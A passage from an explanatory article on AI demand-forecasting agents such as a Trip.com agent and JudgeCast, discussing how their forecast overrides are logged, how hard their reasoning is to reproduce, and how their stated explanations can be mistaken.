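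Demand planners make the same kinds of mistake. The last type would occur if a planner raised the forecast for a promotion but did not lower it for the weeks after, when customers who had stocked up would buy less.

### Can a company log and repeat an AI override?

The Trip.com agent keeps a better log than most planners do. It saves the dates, operation, reason, evidence and confidence score for each change, and keeps the original forecast in the table. Anyone can therefore recalculate an adjustment, such as 1,012 multiplied by 0.60, without running the language model. JudgeCast saves its ratings, the resulting change and a written rationale for each case it accepts into its memory. A company would also need to save the rejected cases, because it cannot work out how often the method fails from the successes alone.

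Repeating the reasoning is harder because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may change or withdraw it. Both systems also add to their memory over time, so an exact rerun needs a dated copy of that memory as well as the instructions and the model version. Both papers give only one error figure for each test, without the spread over repeated runs. A company can measure that spread by running the same 100 cases several times before it lets the system change any orders. JudgeCast also worked with Qwen3.5-27B, which a company can run on its own computers and so keep unchanged.

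Even when the log is complete, the stated reason may be wrong. Kwon and colleagues say that a set of ratings can produce the right number without describing the factors' true effects. If the program attributes to a promotion sales that the weather caused, its explanation will look convincing and its next promotional forecast may be too high.

The Trip.com agent's instructions also give a user's request less weight than any other kind of evidence. A change based only on a user's instruction gets a confidence score of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for a change backed by one strong piece of evidence. This sensibly guards against hunches, but it would give too little weight to a planner's report of a confirmed order from a new customer with no sales history. The planner should be able to attach the order as evidence, and the system should treat it as a fact.
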